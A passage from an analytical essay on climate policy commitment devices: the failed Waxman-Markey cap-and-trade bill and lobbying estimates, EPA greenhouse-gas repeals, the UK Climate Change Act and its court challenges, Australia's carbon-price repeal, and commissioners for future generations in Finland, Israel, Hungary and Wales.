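The treaty's negotiators also exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because they thought only 0.5 per cent would escape and use would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study published in April which found that this use had instead grown by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 per cent escapes. The study estimates that this could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. It evidently measures recovery differently from WMO, since a seven-year delay from WMO's date of 2040 would end in 2047.

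### The Waxman-Markey bill

In 2009 the Democratic representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey introduced a bill to limit carbon emissions through cap and trade. Under this system, the government issues a fixed number of permits each year, and companies must hand one in for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. A company that can cut emissions cheaply does so and sells its spare permits to one that can't. The government lowers the number of permits over time. Waxman-Markey would have reduced the emissions it covered to 17 per cent below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83 per cent below by 2050.

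The House of Representatives passed the bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. In the Senate, supporters needed 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and gave up in July 2010 without a vote. *Political lobbying and climate policy*, from emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, lists the usual explanations: Democrats lost their sixtieth seat after Senator Edward Kennedy died, President Obama prioritized health care, and the Tea Party movement was pulling Republicans to the right. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to measure how much lobbying had contributed.

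### Putting a number on the lobbying

Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against the Waxman–Markey bill, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from the University of Chicago institute EPIC. *Mathematical Modeling, Analysis and Simulation Utilizing Machine Learning Tools* (2025) gives this as 14 per cent of all US lobbying expenditure in the period. Because the total combines spending on both sides, it does not show what the lobbying achieved.

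Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, began by estimating what each listed company stood to gain or lose. They used Intrade, an online market where people bet on whether the United States would have a cap-and-trade system by the end of 2010. The price of the bet served as a running estimate of the bill's chances. If a company's shares usually fell when those chances rose, after allowing for movements in the whole stock market, investors expected the bill to hurt it. In simplified form,

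*r* = *a* + *b* × *m* + *g* × Δ*p*,

where *r* is the return on the company's shares, *m* the return on the whole market, and Δ*p* the change in the bill's chances. The coefficient *g* is the effect on the company's value of moving from no chance to certainty. Suppose the chances rise by 10 percentage points in a week, and a power company's shares do 0.4 per cent worse than the market would predict. Certain passage would then lower its value by 4 per cent, or $800 million if the company is worth $20 billion. A real estimate would average over many such weeks. As DeSmog's *Lobbying Against Key US Climate Regulation 'Cost Society $60 Billion,' Study Finds* (2019) explains, the method avoids relying on what companies said about their own interests.

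Meng and Rode compared these stakes with lobbying records and found that companies with more at stake spent more. To work out what the spending achieved, they used a model from game theory in which a company keeps spending until another dollar of lobbying would bring it less than a dollar of expected benefit. For example, a company with $800 million at stake would stop when another $8 million moved the bill's chances by only one percentage point. They could therefore infer from a company's stakes and spending how effective it believed its lobbying to be.

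Meng and Rode concluded that companies expecting losses lobbied more effectively than companies expecting gains, and that extra spending brought diminishing returns on both sides. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 to 42 per cent. They put the expected social cost of that 13-point drop at $60 billion in 2018 prices, which implies that the bill would have been worth about $460 billion to society.

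### How far to trust the estimate

The first step depends on Intrade, a small market whose prices a few traders could move. Other news may also have affected both the bill and particular companies. A fall in the price of natural gas, for instance, would hurt some power companies and make a carbon cap cheaper to meet. The method also cannot value the stakes of organisations without publicly traded shares, such as private companies, environmental groups and trade associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the bill's most prominent opponents.

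The model's assumption that companies lobby until further spending stops being profitable is more doubtful. Companies may copy their competitors, or keep the same lobbyists working whatever Congress is discussing. If they misjudge what lobbying achieves, their spending reflects their beliefs about lobbying rather than its real effect. Researchers also cannot test a probability of 42 per cent against a single failed bill.

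The $60 billion is less certain still, because it depends on an estimate of what the bill was worth. Such estimates usually count climate damage worldwide, and US government economists suggested in 2010 that only 7 to 23 per cent of that damage would fall on the United States. If Sunstein is right about how governments decide, a benefit that went mostly to foreigners would not have persuaded Congress even without lobbyists. US emissions also fell without the bill, partly because cheap gas replaced coal. Net emissions were about 13 per cent below their 2005 level in 2019 and 21 per cent below it in 2020, during the pandemic. The bill would therefore have achieved less by 2020 than its supporters expected, although its cap would have kept tightening for another thirty years.

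The study estimates that lobbying raised the bill's chance of failure from 45 to 58 per cent. Even taken at face value, these figures attribute less than a quarter of the total risk to lobbying, so they do not show that it was the main reason the bill failed. The finding that lobbying made failure more likely is more convincing than the estimate of how much, because it fits Olson's argument and the bill's losers were easy to identify.

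### Did free permits buy support?

Obama had campaigned on auctioning all the permits. His budget director, Peter Orszag, warned Congress in 2009 that giving them away would be the largest corporate welfare programme in American history. Waxman and Markey nevertheless wrote a bill that would give away about 85 per cent of them in the early years, because they needed votes from districts that depended on coal and heavy industry.

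Free permits can compensate companies without weakening the cap. Suppose a company emits 10 million tonnes and permits cost $15 each. If it has to buy them all, it pays $150 million. With 8 million free permits, it pays $30 million. Either way, cutting one more tonne is worth $15, because the company can buy one permit fewer or sell a spare one. Total emissions depend only on the number of permits. The public, however, loses the auction revenue. In Europe, many power companies received free permits after 2005, raised their prices anyway and kept the profit. Waxman-Markey tried to prevent this by giving permits to local electricity distributors on condition that they passed the benefit on to customers.

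The bargain won just enough support for the bill to pass the House. The main association of power companies supported the bill after negotiating its share of the permits. So did the US Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of environmental groups and large companies that included DuPont. Oil refiners received only about 2 per cent of the permits, although they would have been responsible for the emissions from the fuel they sold. In February 2010 BP, ConocoPhillips and the machinery maker Caterpillar left the partnership.

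Meng and Rode propose better targeting of free permits. emLab argues that giving more of them to the companies most likely to lobby against a bill would make it more likely to pass. The refiners' experience is consistent with this. But rewarding opponents gives every company a reason to oppose the bill, or to pretend to. Estimates based on share prices would make pretending harder.

Permits also could not win the bill the support it lacked in the Senate. The political scientist Theda Skocpol argued in 2013 that its supporters had concentrated on bargaining with companies in Washington and neglected to build a popular movement, while conservative voters were pushing Republicans away from compromise on climate. Rick Boucher, a Democrat from a coal district in Virginia, negotiated concessions for the coal industry, voted for the bill and lost his seat in 2010 after 28 years. One defeat in a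 bad year for Democrats is weak evidence that voters punished support for the bill, but it would have worried senators from coal states.

Later events also suggest that such bargains are fragile. In 2022 the Inflation Reduction Act gave tax credits for clean energy, much of it in Republican districts. Eighteen House Republicans asked their leaders in 2024 not to repeal all the credits. In July 2025 Congress ended many of them early in a large tax and spending bill, and only two House Republicans voted against it. The others may have valued the bill's tax cuts more than the credits.

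### Federal carbon policy in 2026

Congress has limited one group of greenhouse gases, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. In December 2020 Congress passed a law with support from both parties, signed by President Trump, that ordered the EPA to phase them down over 15 years. American chemical companies had already developed replacements and lobbied for the law. This case is better evidence for the importance of industry's interests than the comparison between ozone and carbon, because HFCs and carbon dioxide contribute to the same risk and the same legislature dealt with both. But phasing down HFCs was also a much smaller task than changing how a country produces its energy.

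Federal limits on carbon dioxide depended on the EPA. In 2009 the agency formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which gave it a legal basis to regulate them under the 1970 Clean Air Act. On 12 February 2026 it rescinded that finding for vehicles and repealed all greenhouse gas standards for them from model year 2012 onwards. The repeal took effect on 20 April (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests*).

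The agency disputed the climate science when it proposed the repeal in 2025, but it based the final decision only on a new reading of what the Clean Air Act allows, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026). If the courts accept that reading, stronger evidence of harm would not be enough for a future administration to restore the standards.

The administration then turned to power plants. In August, Chemnick's *Power plant endangerment repeal enters White House review* (2026) reported that the administration planned to permanently end EPA regulation of their carbon emissions. On 14 September, EPA head Lee Zeldin signed a partial repeal of the existing standards, and EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants* sets out a proposal to repeal the rest. Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* describes these steps as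 groundwork for the agency to abandon climate regulation completely.

An administration could do all this without a vote in Congress because Congress had never passed a cap. Waxman-Markey would have been harder to undo, since a repeal would have had to pass both chambers and companies that had bought permits would have had a reason to defend the permits' value. Massachusetts, California and other states have challenged the repeal of the vehicle finding in a case that was still pending on 19 November (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*).

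## The UK Climate Change Act as a limit on later governments

Federal carbon rules in the United States depended on who was president, but Britain tried to make its climate policy less dependent on who governs. The Climate Change Act, which became law in November 2008, legally requires ministers to cut greenhouse gas emissions on a timetable that runs to 2050. It is one of the best-known commitment devices in environmental policy, and governments of both main parties have worked under it for eighteen years.

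### Why a government may turn down a good investment

Suppose a project costs 10 this term and yields 16 next term, so the country would gain 6. A government with an even chance of staying in office, and no interest in benefits that a rival would take credit for, values the yield at only 0.5 × 16 = 8. That is less than the cost of 10, so it declines. Now suppose a law attaches a penalty of 3 to inaction, through embarrassment, lawsuits or lost votes. The government then acts, because it would lose 2 on the project but 3 by refusing.

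Without the law, the government will act only if it has at least a 62.5 per cent chance of staying in office. The law lowers that threshold to just under 44 per cent, so a government that is fairly sure of losing office will still refuse. The penalty can also do harm, because a government certain of re-election would accept a project that costs 10 and yields only 8, since losing 2 is better than losing 3. Such a law works well only if somebody checks that the projects are worthwhile.

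Ministers who value the public benefit no matter who is in power face a similar problem if their rivals would cancel the project. With an even chance of losing power to those rivals, they too expect a benefit of 8. If a law left only a one in four chance that the rivals would cancel the project once in power, the expected benefit would rise to 14 and the project would go ahead.

### Time inconsistency and the central bank model

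Economists also recommend commitment devices for a different problem, called time inconsistency, which would exist even if the same government stayed in office for ever. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that the plan that is best in advance may no longer be best once people have acted on it. One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. The government can announce that it will never pay for flood defences there, but if people build anyway, protecting their houses becomes the sensible policy. People foresee this, so they build. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem can arise even when households are identical and agree on what the government should do.

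Climate policy has both problems. A government might promise a high carbon price so that companies build wind farms. Once the wind farms are running, it could cut the price to please consumers, and the turbines would keep operating. Companies that expect this will not build them. A possible change of government makes the promise even less credible, but companies would have reason to doubt it even if the same government stayed in power permanently.

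The usual model for a remedy is the independent central bank. Once employers and unions have agreed wages based on a government's promise of low inflation, the government is tempted to stimulate the economy to reduce unemployment quickly. Employers and unions learn to expect this and agree higher wages, so inflation rises with no lasting gain in jobs. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* presents both this argument and a political one from Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, that governments like inflation because creating money brings them revenue. Giving unelected officials control of interest rates, as Britain did in 1997, helps with both problems.

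Climate policy is harder to delegate to an independent body than monetary policy. A central bank relies mainly on one instrument, and its results show within a few years. Cutting emissions involves changes to taxes, planning, farming and home heating, and few democracies would let unelected officials decide who pays for them. The British Act therefore has experts advise ministers, who make the decisions.

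### How the Act works

The Act originally required emissions in 2050 to be at least 80 per cent below their 1990 level. In 2019 Parliament raised the target to 100 per cent, or net zero, which means forests and other methods of removal must absorb as much as the country still emits.

Under the *Climate Change Act 2008*, the responsible minister must set a limit on emissions for each five-year period, called a carbon budget, and must keep the country within it. Both Houses of Parliament vote on each budget. From the fourth budget onward, the minister must set each one at least eleven and a half years before its period begins. The Act's official notes explain that this is meant to provide medium-term certainty, which a company deciding whether to build a wind farm lacks.

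Before setting a budget, the minister must consider the advice of the Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts, and must publish reasons if the budget differs from the committee's recommendation. The minister must also prepare policies for meeting the budgets and report those policies to Parliament. The committee publishes a progress report every year, and the government must reply.

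| Period | Limit (million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 3,018 | Met, with 36 to spare |
| 2013–2017 | 2,782 | Met, with 384 to spare |
| 2018–2022 | 2,544 | Met, with 391 to spare |
| 2023–2027 | 1,950 | On track in 2026 |
| 2028–2032 | 1,725 | On track in 2026 |
| 2033–2037 | 965 | Includes international aviation and shipping |
| 2038–2042 | 535 | Includes international aviation and shipping |

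A drawback of the long lead time is that it makes it easy for ministers to promise cuts their successors will have to deliver. Britain must hold at least two general elections before the seventh budget begins in January 2038, so the ministers who set it will probably not have to meet it. According to Westminster Brief's *Climate Change* (2026), when the energy minister Katie White proposed that budget in June 2026, she warned MPs against the temptation to leave hard decisions to "another Parliament, another Government or another generation". Setting a distant target can be a way of leaving those decisions to others, unless the duty to prepare policies forces ministers to start early.

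### Why almost everyone voted for it

The House of Commons passed the bill in October 2008 by 463 votes to 3. Grantham Research Institute's *The Climate Change Act* notes that Parliament also approved the first four carbon budgets almost unanimously. Friends of the Earth had campaigned for such a law since 2005, and David Cameron had made the environment part of his effort to modernise the Conservative Party. Centre for Public Impact's *Green legislation* reports that the Conservatives wanted stricter, annual targets, and that business leaders from companies including Shell and BP had written to Tony Blair in favour of a low-carbon economy. Unlike the American cap-and-trade bill a year later, the UK bill imposed duties on ministers and no direct costs on companies, so industry had little reason to fight it.

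Support for the bill was less solid than the final vote suggests. In a motion titled *Official Opposition And Climate Change Bill*, the Labour MP Challen (2008) complained that far fewer than a third of Conservative MPs had voted for it at its second reading in June. Peter Lilley, one of the few Conservatives who opposed it, pointed out that the government's own assessment put the possible cost as high as £205 billion and the benefit no higher than £110 billion. The government later published a new assessment with much larger benefits, but most MPs had already voted, so the cost-benefit estimates had plainly not persuaded them.

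The turnover problem suggests a further motive for Labour, which was well behind in the polls for most of 2008. A party that expects to lose has good reason to restrict its successor. Building's *We're now world leaders on climate policy, government claims* reported the government as saying that the law would "tie this and future governments" to binding targets. Labour's motive does not explain why the Conservatives, who expected to win, agreed to the restrictions.

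### What the courts can enforce

Campaigners have twice taken the government to court over its plans for the sixth carbon budget and won both times. In the first case, ministers had approved a strategy whose measurable policies would achieve about 95 per cent of the emissions cuts it required. Holgate (2022), in *Friends of the Earth Limited v Secretary of State for Business*, accepted that the measurable policies did not have to reach 100 per cent. But the Act makes the minister responsible for the decision, and officials had not told the minister how much each policy would contribute or what would make up the other 5 per cent. Parliament had not received this information either. The judge ordered a new report by the end of March 2023 and left the strategy in force.

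The new plan also failed in court. In a briefing from late 2022, officials had low or very low confidence in nearly half of the emissions savings needed for the sixth carbon budget (Sheldon 2024, *Friends of the Earth v Secretary of State for Energy Security*). According to the law firm Linklaters' summary of the ruling, the court found it irrational for the minister to assume that every policy would deliver in full when the evidence did not justify this. The government had until October 2025 to produce another plan, which it published that month (Climate Litigation Database, *R(Friends of the Earth Ltd) v Secretary of State for Energy Security*).

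Both rulings were about whether ministers had planned properly. A judge cannot choose the policies. The Act sets no fine for missing a budget, but ministers would have to tell Parliament how they meant to make up the excess in later periods. In the example, the penalty of 3 consists of bad publicity, legal costs and the work of redoing the plan. That penalty was enough to make two governments rewrite their plans, but it may not be enough to make one pay for an expensive heating programme.

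### How much the Act has achieved

Britain has met all three completed carbon budgets, but only partly because of the Act. The recession cut emissions by nearly 9 per cent in 2009 alone. The Climate Change Committee attributed the large margin on the second budget mainly to the recession's lasting effects and to changes in how the government accounted for the European carbon market. The pandemic helped Britain meet the third.

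The decline of coal was a more durable success. Coal generated about 40 per cent of Britain's electricity in 2012, and the last coal power station closed in September 2024. A British carbon tax on power stations, introduced in 2013, made coal more expensive than gas. European pollution rules closed old plants, and subsidies paid for wind farms. None of these policies needed the Act, although the carbon budgets gave ministers a reason to adopt the British ones.

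For a study published in 2021, Alina Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser and Jared Finnegan interviewed 33 people involved with the Act about its influence. Interviewees credited the Act with giving climate policy a longer horizon and the Climate Change Committee with improving the quality of debate. A companion study found that politicians in both government and opposition used the committee's analysis in Parliament. However, people who have spent years working with an institution may overrate it, and politicians may cite the committee's analysis without changing their decisions because of it.

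A dispute in 2011 is better evidence that the Act can limit later governments. The Treasury wanted a looser fourth budget than the committee had advised. Cameron, by then prime minister, accepted the committee's figure but promised a review in 2014. The Act allows ministers to alter a budget only if circumstances have changed significantly. The committee advised that they had not, and the government left the budget unchanged. The Act therefore helped hold a government to a budget that its own Treasury had opposed, four years after the party that introduced the Act lost office.

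Yet later governments found it much easier to abandon policies than targets. Ministers reduced support for home insulation in 2013, ended subsidies for new onshore wind farms in 2015, and in 2023 postponed a ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035, all without having to change a carbon budget.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. argued in 2009 that the Act set targets without identifying policies that could meet them, and that Britain would have to decarbonise at a rate no large economy had managed. He was too pessimistic about the first target, a 34 per cent cut by 2020, which Britain reached several years early, but his complaint about missing policies has held up better. In June 2026 the Climate Change Committee found that the government had no plan for 17 per cent of the cuts needed to meet Britain's 2030 target under the Paris climate agreement, according to Carbon Brief (2026).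 Zemo's *Climate Change Committee urges faster electrification in latest progress report* (2026) reports that emissions fell by only 1.8 per cent in 2025, and that transport and buildings are now the hardest problems. Cutting those emissions involves replacing millions of boilers and cars, which affects households far more directly than closing a few dozen power stations did.

### Australia's repeal of its carbon price

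A climate law can be repealed quickly, as Australia's carbon price was after two years. Before the 2010 election the prime minister, Julia Gillard, promised not to introduce a carbon tax. She then needed the Greens to govern, and in 2011 the lower house passed a carbon price by 74 votes to 72. From July 2012 several hundred of the largest emitters paid A$23 a tonne. The opposition leader, Tony Abbott, promised to "axe the tax", won the 2013 election, and secured its repeal in July 2014.

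The government had tried to protect the policy by compensating households with tax cuts and higher benefits, and heavy industry with free permits. But Abbott promised to keep the tax cuts and benefits while removing the tax, so most households had no reason to defend it. Companies were due to start trading permits in 2015, and if they had held valuable permits by then, some might have resisted repeal.

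The British and Australian laws differ in at least two ways that could explain why only the British one survived. Australia's passed by two votes against united opposition from the conservative parties, while Britain's had support from all the main parties. Australia's also put a visible price on energy, whereas Britain's set targets and left the unpopular measures for later. Australia's law is more comparable to Britain's carbon tax on power stations, which ministers froze in 2014 because they were worried about energy bills. The British Act may have survived partly because it imposed few direct costs on voters.

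Australia's climate advisory body proved harder to remove than its carbon price. Abbott also tried to abolish the Climate Change Authority, which resembles the British committee, but the Senate would not agree. The authority had few staff and little influence until a new government gave it a larger role in 2022.

### The promise to repeal

In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the UK Climate Change Act if her party won the next general election, arguing that it had made energy more expensive. Ward (2025) disputes the case for repeal in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*, which comes from the London School of Economics institute that has produced much of the favourable research on the Act.

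The seventh carbon budget was the first real test of the divided Parliament. The energy secretary, Miliband (2026), proposed limiting emissions to about 87 per cent below 1990 levels. On 23 June the House of Lords voted by 61 to 60 for a motion, with no legal effect, regretting that the budget would raise energy prices and push industry abroad, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). The Commons approved the budget the next day by 329 votes to 93. TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) shows that the 85 Conservative and six Reform UK MPs who voted all opposed it. Only three MPs had voted against the Act as a whole in 2008.

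On 2 September the Conservative MP Andrew Bowie was listed to propose a bill to repeal the Act, under a procedure that rarely produces a law (UK Parliament, *Ten Minute Rule Motion*, 2026). In November, Paul reported in *Cop out?* (2026) that the cost of living had displaced the environment among the concerns of voters and many politicians. The Act remained in force, but its opponents could now campaign openly against it rather than having to find a way round it.

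Parliament could repeal the Act by a simple majority, and the threat of repeal can affect investment before any vote. A company considering a factory that will pay for itself only under strict carbon limits must now allow for the chance that those limits will be removed. Contracts protect investors more strongly than the Act does. The government guarantees many wind and solar farms a price for 15 or 20 years, and a successor that broke those contracts would face claims for compensation. The owners would have a financial reason and legal grounds to sue, as the states did over BRIC.

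### The objection to binding successors

The democratic objection to the Act is that people who vote in 2029 should be able to choose their own energy policy. Their government will instead inherit emissions limits that earlier Parliaments set for the years up to 2042, using forecasts of prices and technology that may prove wrong. Having been made earlier does not make a decision wiser, yet campaigners can use the courts to enforce these limits against ministers elected to do something else.

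Supporters can reply that the Act binds later governments only loosely. Ministers can reject the committee's advice if they give reasons, they can alter a budget when circumstances change, and Parliament can repeal the Act. A government that wants to abandon the policy has to do so publicly instead of letting it lapse. Inaction also restricts later voters, who must live with the carbon dioxide that earlier governments allowed into the atmosphere.

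The reply is persuasive for this Act, but it depends on any new majority being able to repeal it. Such a law protects a long-term policy against neglect and quiet weakening much better than against a party that wins an election by promising to end it. Making repeal harder would give investors more certainty but would also strengthen the democratic objection.

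## Parliamentary committees and commissioners for future generations

The UK Climate Change Act protects future people on one subject, and only because campaigners are willing to take ministers to court. People not yet born cannot vote, lobby or sue, so several parliaments have given an office the job of representing them on almost any subject.

*Democratic Governance for the Future* (Rose and Hoffmann, 2026) describes four of the best-known offices. The table gives their figures, and the Hungarian column covers only the years before the government downgraded the office.

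| | Finland | Israel | Hungary | Wales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Committee of 17 MPs | Commissioner inside parliament | Independent ombudsman | Independent commissioner |
| Strongest power | Proposes resolutions to parliament | Could delay bills | Could suspend harmful administrative measures | Public bodies must answer recommendations |
| Yearly budget | €70,000 for research, plus staff | 2 million shekels (about €400,000) | 160 million forints (under €1 million) | £1.6 million |
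| Staff | 4 | Up to 4 | 35 | 27 |
| Who appoints | Parties in parliament | Speaker, from a public committee's shortlist | Parliament, by two-thirds | Welsh Government |
| Survival | Since 1993, permanent since 2000 | 2001–2006 | 2008–2011, then downgraded | Since 2016 |

### Finland's Committee for the Future

Once each parliamentary term, the Finnish government writes a report on long-term questions and the Committee for the Future publishes a reply. The committee does not handle ordinary bills. It can propose resolutions that bind the government if the whole parliament passes them, but it seldom proposes anything specific enough to trouble ministers, probably because its members work by consensus.

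No particular law stands out as the committee's achievement. Finland's foresight system helped the country fulfil commitments such as its low-carbon roadmaps for 2035, according to Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, a June 2026 report from the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA and the Grantham Research Institute. But the committee is only one part of the foresight system, which also includes ministries, universities and the prime minister's office. Two long-serving members of the committee later became prime minister. They may have taken its habits into government, or the committee may have attracted ambitious politicians.

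The committee's reply comes late in the term, when the government has little time left to act on it. To make use of the electoral cycle, Finnish ministries now aim to publish their own assessments about six months before an election, so that parties can use them in their manifestos. Senior civil servants then list the problems that the next coalition will have to deal with.

### Israel's power of delay

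In 2001 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, created a Commissioner for Future Generations, and the former judge Shlomo Shoham took the post. According to a guide by the Knesset Commission for Future Generations, the Knesset had to send the commissioner every bill. If Shoham declared a bill relevant to future generations, the committee examining it had to invite him and give him reasonable time to prepare an opinion. Because he decided how much time was reasonable, he could delay a bill, which mattered most for budget measures with a deadline.

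The clearest example of Shoham's influence is a law that brought disabled children into ordinary schools. Rose and Hoffmann report that he privately threatened government representatives with a delay and that the law then passed quickly. Its main beneficiaries, however, were children already alive. Rose and Hoffmann count 93 of his office's 166 legislative initiatives (56 per cent) as successes, but nobody knows how many would have succeeded without him.

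Shoham rarely used the power of delay, and only behind the scenes. He thought using it openly risked "drawing antagonism from all sides", according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017). A simple majority could also change the law that had created his post. Despite his restraint, the Knesset left the post vacant when his term ended in 2006 and formally abolished it in 2010.

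Members complained about the cost and about interference in their work. Interference is the more convincing reason, because an office with four staff cost the state little. The commissioner had also lost his main sponsor, Yosef Lapid, who proposed the law. Lapid had led Shinui, a small liberal party that lost all its seats in the 2006 election.

### Hungary's ombudsman

Hungary's parliament created its Ombudsman for Future Generations almost unanimously in 2007, after limiting the job mainly to the environment. Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, took office in May 2008. He could investigate complaints, demand confidential information and have laws reviewed in the courts. Authorities had 30 days to answer his recommendations. In his first 18 months his office handled 422 complaints and opened 271 investigations.

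Fülöp stopped a change to the development plan for Budapest's 15th district that would have covered more land with buildings and increased pollution. This is firmer evidence of influence than a count of opinions or speeches, because the authorities dropped a specific plan. But the district's current residents benefited at least as much as their descendants.

Removing the ombudsman required a two-thirds majority in parliament, which normally protects an official well. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's coalition won two-thirds of the seats. The following year it placed the office under the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, and Fülöp needed that commissioner's agreement to use most of his powers. He resigned in September 2012.

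Fülöp had come into conflict with a wealthy supporter of the government, so his work may have provoked the change. But Orbán's coalition also merged the ombudsmen for civil rights and minorities into the same office, closed the data protection ombudsman's office and limited the Constitutional Court's powers. It would probably have weakened an independent ombudsman even if Fülöp had never obstructed anything.

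### Wales and the M4 relief road

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to set long-term objectives and take reasonable steps to meet them. The Future Generations Commissioner can review a body's progress and make recommendations. The body must follow them or publish its reasons for refusing, much as British ministers must when they reject the Climate Change Committee's advice on a carbon budget. One person close to the Welsh office told Averchenkova and colleagues that the commissioner "doesn't have the power to stop things from happening".

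Supporters most often cite the M4 relief road, a planned 22.5-kilometre motorway around Newport that would have cost £1.4 billion. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, argued that it was incompatible with the Act and that public transport would do more for the quarter of Welsh families without a car. In June 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road. Averchenkova and colleagues report that he publicly called the Act instrumental in the decision.

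Drakeford might have rejected the road for other reasons alone. He said that the government could not justify the cost given its other priorities, and he gave more weight than the planning inspector to the damage to the Gwent Levels, a protected wetland. The inspector had heard Howe's objections and still recommended building the road. Drakeford had also, only six months earlier, replaced a first minister who favoured it. The Act gave him a respectable argument for a decision he may have wanted to make anyway.

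The M4 decision is also a weak test of whether the office can overcome short-termism, because cancelling the road saved money immediately. A harder test would be a decision to spend heavily now for a benefit that comes after the next election. The record on prevention, which often requires such spending, is poor. The Auditor General for Wales found that the Act was not producing the "system-wide change that was intended", and that health services and financial planners had not done enough to prevent problems.

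In March 2026 a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, similarly found that public bodies still put short-term budget pressures first and that the Act lacks the power to hold them to account (Senedd, *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised*, 2026). According to the Caerphilly Observer, Mick Antoniw, a Labour member who had scrutinised the original bill, warned that the Act could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise".

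The office's own measures are more favourable. In Future Generations Cymru's *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026), the commissioner's office reports that 86 per cent of stakeholders surveyed had a positive impression of it. Everyone who attended its training in 2024–25 reported knowing more afterwards, but neither figure is evidence that a public body changed a decision.

### Too strong to keep or too weak to matter

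An office that can obstruct a government gives that government a reason to abolish it. Suppose closing the office would do the government 3 units of political harm through bad publicity and lost support. Ministers will tolerate the office if it blocks plans worth 2 units to the government, but will close it if it blocks plans worth 5. A commissioner who understands this will block less than 3 units' worth of plans, even if the law allows more. In that case, more legal power makes no difference unless closing the office would also do the government more harm.

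Shoham's caution fits this account, but weak offices have not been safe either. Rose (2024), in *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?*, compared eight independent bodies and scored their formal powers out of 21. The original Hungarian office scored 19, the Israeli one 15 and the Welsh one 12. A French council that lasted from 1993 to 1995 scored 6. Rose classed a body as strong if it rested on an ordinary act of parliament or the constitution and had at least one power that others could not ignore.

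| | Still active | Dismantled |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Wales | Israel, Hungary's original ombudsman |
| Weak | Canada, Malta, Hungary's deputy commissioner | France, UK Sustainable Development Commission |

Rose concludes that bodies last longest when they are neither too strong nor too weak, but eight cases cannot establish this. If four of the eight had closed at random, there would have been a 50% chance that at least two of the three strong ones were among them.

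Weak bodies can also survive while doing little. In 2015 all the members of Malta's Guardian of Future Generations resigned because they had too little money to do the job. The government appointed new members the next year, and the Guardian now has a budget of €70,000, but its ministry's recent annual reports contain little about its work. Parliamentary committees like Finland's threaten governments even less, yet three of the 12 that Averchenkova and colleagues list have closed. Those in Argentina and Brazil ended after a change of majority or when their main sponsors lost influence.

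Averchenkova and colleagues interviewed only seven people, all of whom work on institutions for future generations or campaign for them. The interviewees most often named cross-party support as what protects an office. They also praised the Welsh Act's legal basis and the public consultation that preceded it. When they spoke in March and April 2026, Labour had led the Welsh Government for as long as the Welsh commissioner's office had existed, so the office had never been through a change of governing party.

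A related objection is that short-sighted politicians would never create a strong office. The philosopher Michael Kates compared expecting them to do so to pulling oneself up by one's own bootstraps. Israel and Hungary created strong offices anyway, both during periods of weak growth and high unemployment. One reason may be that politicians get immediate credit for creating such an office, while the inconvenience comes later and may fall on somebody else.

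### Stronger proposals

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill (2021) propose four ways to give future people more influence: government research institutes, assessments of how policies affect posterity, citizens' assemblies and a legislative chamber for future generations. Tyler John had defended the first three in his talk on short-termism, *Representing future generations*.

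The research institutes would study the long-term effects of policies and record which politicians had supported them. John expects the institutes to be cheap and relatively non-partisan. His American example, the Office of Technology Assessment, was fairly cheap and non-partisan, but a new Republican majority in Congress stopped its funding in 1995. Governments may also already have the information they need. British ministers and officials, for example, had plenty of warnings about their pandemic plans and did not act on them.

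Posterity impact assessments would extend the environmental assessments that many countries already require. A British bill promoted by the campaigner Lord Bird would have made the government estimate the effects of each new law over 25 years or explain why it had not. John objects to any cut-off, because politicians could push costs beyond it. For example, a plant might earn £20 million a year for 25 years and then cost £1.5 billion to clean up in year 30. A 25-year assessment would show a gain of £500 million, but over its whole life the plant would lose £1 billion, before discounting. Without a cut-off, though, assessments would rely on forecasts for the next century, which are so uncertain that officials could defend almost any figure. Assessments can also become a formality, which is Antoniw's worry about Wales.

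The proposed citizens' assemblies would consist of randomly chosen people who hear from experts, discuss long-term policy and advise the government. Members would not need votes or donations, and short terms would make them harder to bribe. Averchenkova and colleagues cite research showing that well-run assemblies make their members more forward-looking. They also cite experiments in which people who spoke as members of an imagined future generation supported more ambitious policies. However, people find it easier to support sacrifices in an experiment than to make them. Governments can also ignore the advice. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate assembly "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them.

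A chamber for future generations would be much harder to ignore because it would help to make the law. It would represent people who will live later, as existing upper houses often represent regions. Politicians could not close it as easily as the Knesset closed Shoham's office, especially if the constitution protected it. But they would first have to agree to give up some of their power, and no country has tried such a chamber.

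### Who speaks for people who do not exist yet

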